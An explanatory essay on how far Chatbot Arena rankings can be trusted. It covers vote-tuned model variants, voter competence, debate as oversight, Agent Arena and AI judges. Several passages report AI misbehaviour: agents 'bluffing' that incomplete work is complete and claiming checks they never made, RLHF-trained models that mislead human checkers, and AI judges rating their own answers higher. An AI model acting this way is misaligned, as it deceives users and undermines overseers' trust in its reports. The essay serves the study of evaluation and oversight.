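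A retired model keeps the score it earned on old prompts. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, so an older model that was good at Russian or Chinese may now rank too low. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and retired one halfway through, just as the mix of tasks changed. The final ranking differed from the ranking when all four stayed. But they gave the models extreme strengths and weaknesses. One model's chance of beating another fell from 90% on the first task to 20% on the second. The simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking, but not how much they distorted Arena's. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

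### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of tuning for votes is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta released the model on 5 April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. This version gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. When Arena added the downloadable version a few days later, it ranked 32nd, more than 100 points lower.

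Luck can't account for such a gap. If all 27 private variants had been identical, choosing the highest-scoring one would have added only about 13 points after 3,000 votes each. Most of the difference must come from voters' preference for the tuned version. With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, that version dropped from second place to fifth, so those features explain only part of its success. Some of the remaining advantage may have been real quality, but Meta did not release the experimental version, so outside researchers could not compare it with the released model on the same tests.

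Arena said at the time that Meta should have stated more clearly that it had customized the model to appeal to human preferences. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and changed its rules to prevent similar confusion. Later that month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick that ranked near the top. He said that the released version had no such tuning and that people should be careful with benchmarks like this.

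Zuckerberg had an interest in playing down a leaderboard on which his released model had done badly, but the two results fit his account. Requiring the ranked model to be the released one prevents a developer from advertising one model and shipping another. The developer can still tune the released model for votes, and then every user gets the style that won them.

### Arena's income

Arena has financial ties to the companies it ranks. In May 2025 it raised $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had also invested in the model developers Mistral and xAI. Arena raised a further $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It has sold evaluations since September 2025, and customers who buy them can also receive samples of the votes and conversations behind the results.

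This gives Arena a reason to keep large laboratories happy, and it lets paying customers learn more about what voters like. But Arena also has a reason to resist pressure from those customers, because a ranking they could buy would soon lose its value to all of them. When the founders announced the company in April 2025, they promised that the leaderboard would never be biased for or against any developer.

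In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena also pointed to its published policy and open datasets. Outsiders can use these to check parts of the ranking, but they can't see how many variants a customer tried, because the released data omit private battles. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers for this number and for a record showing that they fixed the list of candidates before seeing any results. Their statistical correction works only for a fixed list, so it does not cover a developer that uses the votes on its first variants to build the next ones.

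## Whether voters can judge answers beyond their expertise

Even if every developer entered only one model and published its score, the ranking would depend on whether voters recognize the better answer, including to questions they couldn't have answered themselves. The ranking may still be reliable because judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and many weakly informed votes can add up to a reliable result.

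### Why weak votes might be enough

Most people can check a finished sudoku faster than they can solve one. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in AI models. The researchers gave models 500 hard exam questions with known answers, then had each model judge the others' answers without the key. Accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering from weaker to stronger models.

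On Arena, however, the models improve much faster than the people judging them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites earlier research which found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize. So although judging an answer is easier than writing one, that advantage may not keep voters' judgments reliable for long.

The case for adding up votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who analyzed majority decisions in 1785. If voters err independently and each is right 52% of the time, the majority of 1,001 voters is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of 10,001 is almost always right.

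Both conditions can fail. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 specialists in website optimization guessed which version had won in each of 50 real A/B tests, experiments that show different versions to different visitors. Individually they were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of the 50 tests. Their guesses were so alike that the 15 counted statistically as fewer than two independent judges, so adding more people of the same kind would not have helped.

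### When style outweighs accuracy

A simple calculation shows how little it takes to reverse a ranking. Model S answers 95% of questions correctly and model T 80%, and their errors are independent. On 19% of questions only S is right, and on 4% only T is. Suppose voters spot the one correct answer in a fifth of those cases and otherwise choose on style. If *s* is the share of style-based choices that S wins, then

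$$P(S \text{ wins}) = 0.2 \times 0.19 + (1 - 0.2 \times 0.23)\,s = 0.038 + 0.954\,s$$

| T's share of style-based choices | S's share of votes | S's lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.5% | 10 |
| 51.6% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 55% | 46.7% | −23 |

If style favors neither model, 10,000 votes give a margin of error of about one percentage point, which is small enough to show that S is ahead. But if T wins 55% of the style-based choices, T comes out ahead, and more votes only make the wrong order look more certain. For S to lead, voters would then have to spot the correct answer 58% of the time instead of 20%.

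A 55% share is plausible, since a moderate advantage in bold text alone was associated with a 54% win rate on the French voting site Compar:IA. Arena's style control would remove part of such an advantage. The better model may also have the better style, and style would then help rank it first.

The problem gets harder as models improve. If S is right 99% of the time and T 96%, S wins only 50.3% of the votes even when style favors neither model. Detecting that lead takes about 107,000 votes, and T can overturn it by winning 50.4% of the choices that voters make on style. So voters who could help separate the chatbots of 2023 may be of little use for separating two models that are nearly always right.

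### Checking voters against experts

In a validation that LMSYS published in 2024, Berkeley graduate students served as experts and re-judged 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, looking up facts. Voters agreed with individual experts 73–83% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. LMSYS attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

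These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo won most battles no matter who judged them. Two judges who usually pick the same model will often agree, even if they never notice the same things. The last column of the table shows how often each pair of judges would agree if they picked GPT-4 Turbo as often as they did, but in randomly chosen battles. These figures are approximate because they ignore ties.

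| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Judges compared | Actual agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% |

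In one comparison the voters did no better than chance, and in the other three they beat it by 5 to 12 points. So they noticed some of what the experts noticed, but less than a reader might infer from an agreement rate of 73–83%.

The voters still put the models in the right order. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 81% of its battles against Llama 2 13B, while the experts gave it 87% and 89%. Those win rates correspond to a lead of about 250 points for the voters and 330 to 370 for the experts. Underestimating the lead is harmless when the models are this far apart, but it makes leads of a few points, like those at the top of the current leaderboard, harder to detect. The 2024 models were also weak by today's standards, and a graduate student with a search engine could find many of their mistakes within minutes.

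### Arena Expert

In November 2025 LMArena launched Arena Expert, a leaderboard for what it calls "the hardest prompts from expert users", which it describes as expert-level problems drawn from real work. The expert label therefore depends on what people ask, and LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* does not mention checking their credentials. The person who writes a prompt also votes on the answers, so specialists usually judge the answers to their own questions. But a student who pastes in a difficult exam question might also count as an expert.

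The two groups of prompts produced very different results in December 2025, with style control applied to both.

| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |

Opus 4.5 was 5 points behind on general prompts, practically a tie, but led by 105 points on expert prompts, enough to win about 65% of decisive votes. Across 139 models, those that reason at length before answering typically gained 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost 9. Versions of GPT-4o lost 29 to 39 points. Long reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.5 gained more without it than with it.

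The general ranking can thus hide a large difference between two models. It is less clear whether the expert voters or the harder questions revealed that difference, since a difficult programming task may expose a weak model to any voter who runs the code. Arena would have to show the same pairs of answers to specialists and lay voters to find out. The expert order could also be wrong, because there is no answer key to check it against.

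Specialists also struggle to judge answers near the limits of their field. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI compare research reports written by AI. Two experts who judged the same pair of reports agreed 58% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

### Stricter voters, same order

If voters were losing the ability to tell answers apart, the stronger of two unchanged models should win less clearly over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* with 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models whose versions had stayed fixed.

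Voters became harder to please. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Among 14 pairs that voters often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters also became harsher, so new visitors don't fully explain the change. Chen and colleagues think people raised their standards as they got used to better AI.

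The order still held, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. This supports Arena's choice to rank models by having people compare two answers rather than rate each one, since a comparison doesn't require a fixed idea of what counts as good.

But a stable ranking can be wrong for years if voters keep favoring the same misleading traits. The models in this study also didn't change, so it can't show how well the same people would judge much stronger ones. The data end in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering.

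### Experiments with known answers

Researchers can test lay judges with questions to which the researchers already know the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answer to each reading question or programming problem. They compared answers from before and after the model's standard training on human preferences (RLHF). The training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

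A developer who tunes a model for Arena votes could get the same result without intending to deceive anyone. Arena's voters have an advantage over these participants because they see two answers. If the answers contradict each other, voters can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

Debate might help voters judge answers beyond their expertise. Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about a story they hadn't read, while two AI models that had access to it argued for opposite answers and quoted passages. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the possible answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes this and similar experiments, and reports that judges did worse with one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than with two opponents. An Arena battle falls somewhere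 between these two setups, because the voter sees two answers but neither model responds to the other.

Newer results are less encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to only 57.6%. On related subtopics, the increase from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant. Judges who were very confident after a debate were right more often, so it might be useful for a voting site to ask people how sure they are, which Arena's four buttons don't record.

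Better procedures also become less effective as models advance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study that tested oversight methods in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

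### Measuring the outcome of real work

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, conclude that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than how well models perform in sustained work with real consequences. They base this on the dispute over private testing and did not measure persuasion themselves. The evidence from voters is more mixed than their conclusion suggests, but Arena's original battles did fail to test sustained work.

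In June 2026 Arena introduced Agent Arena, where models carry out longer jobs with tools such as web search and a command line. The site picks a model at random for each session, so a model can't look good merely because it received easier work. It then compares each model's average outcome with the average expected if every model were equally likely to get the job.

The first version averaged five signals:

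- whether the user finally approved or disapproved of the work;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints;
- whether the user accepted the model's attempt to fix a mistake;
- how many further commands the model needed after one failed;
- whether the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

The first three signals are still user reactions. The other two need no human judgment, but a model can use its tools perfectly and still deliver a wrong financial analysis. Arena revised the signals in November 2026.

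Users have a better chance of noticing errors here because many of them go on to use the work. In one week, they gave the agents 160,480 tasks and downloaded more than 50,000 files.

Some failures remain hidden from users, though. Arena found that agents occasionally present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". In October 2026, Arena published an index of agents' behavior in 90,000 sessions and reported that even leading models sometimes claimed to have made checks they had not made. A user who believes such a claim may well click "approve".

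Agent Arena also has users judge one model at a time rather than compare models side by side. Chen and colleagues found that such verdicts drift as people's standards rise. Arena limits the effect by giving more weight to recent sessions, so that users judge the models by roughly the same standards.

### AI judges

An AI judge can check far more than a visitor would, but whether it corrects voters' mistakes depends on how developers build it. Arena trained its judge, AutoEval, on millions of votes to predict what people prefer. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates AutoEval's public launch to 30 July. AutoEval can rank a new model in under an hour, and for models released after its training data ended, its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. But it learned voters' taste along with their knowledge, and its close match with the live ranking is no evidence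 that either ranking is accurate.

A general-purpose model applies its own standards instead, which may favor its own work. On 30 September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Each model, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest, placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

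Some apparent self-preference may be sound judgment, since a model that writes better answers ought to rank them higher. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw scores of ten judges differed in direction. Kimi K2.6 rated its own answers 1.09 points higher than others, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. The medical result is harder to dismiss, because all the judges ranked the same answers. A leaderboard can reduce the problem by never having a model judge its own answers, though models from the same developer may still favor similar answers.

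AI judges can also be about as useful as an expert. In *The Alien Space of Science*, an AI judge comparing AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other. It matched the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs, but ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

Expert guidance seems to help AI judges agree with experts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), an AI judge built with experts' help matched their ratings of how well answers used sources more closely than two judges that AI coding agents had built from examples alone. However, its correlation with the experts' overall ratings was only 0.37.

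### Unsolved questions and machine-checked proofs

Nie and colleagues tried a different way to test models on questions beyond most people's knowledge. Their benchmark, UQ, contains 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old, had attracted interest and seemed to have an objective answer. Reviewers with doctoral-level training helped make the final selection.

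Such questions have no answer key, so AI validators first screen answers for errors, for example by checking an answer several times and rejecting it unless every check succeeds. Experts then examine the remaining answers. When UQ appeared in August 2025, the best model passed the automated stage on 15% of the questions, and experts had confirmed some of those answers as correct.

An expert who spends days on one answer can find mistakes that thousands of quick votes would miss. But such review is too slow to distinguish between hundreds of models, and a wrong answer that the validators accept still takes an expert's time. UQ also leaves out questions of taste, which make up much of what people ask on Arena.

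In mathematics, a proof assistant can replace the expert's check of each step. Nie and colleagues mention Lean, a language in which a program verifies that every line of a proof follows from the rules. The program can check a proof that no voter could understand, and elegant writing can't make an invalid proof pass. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. This method doesn't work for a travel plan or a letter of condolence, because neither has a formal statement to verify.
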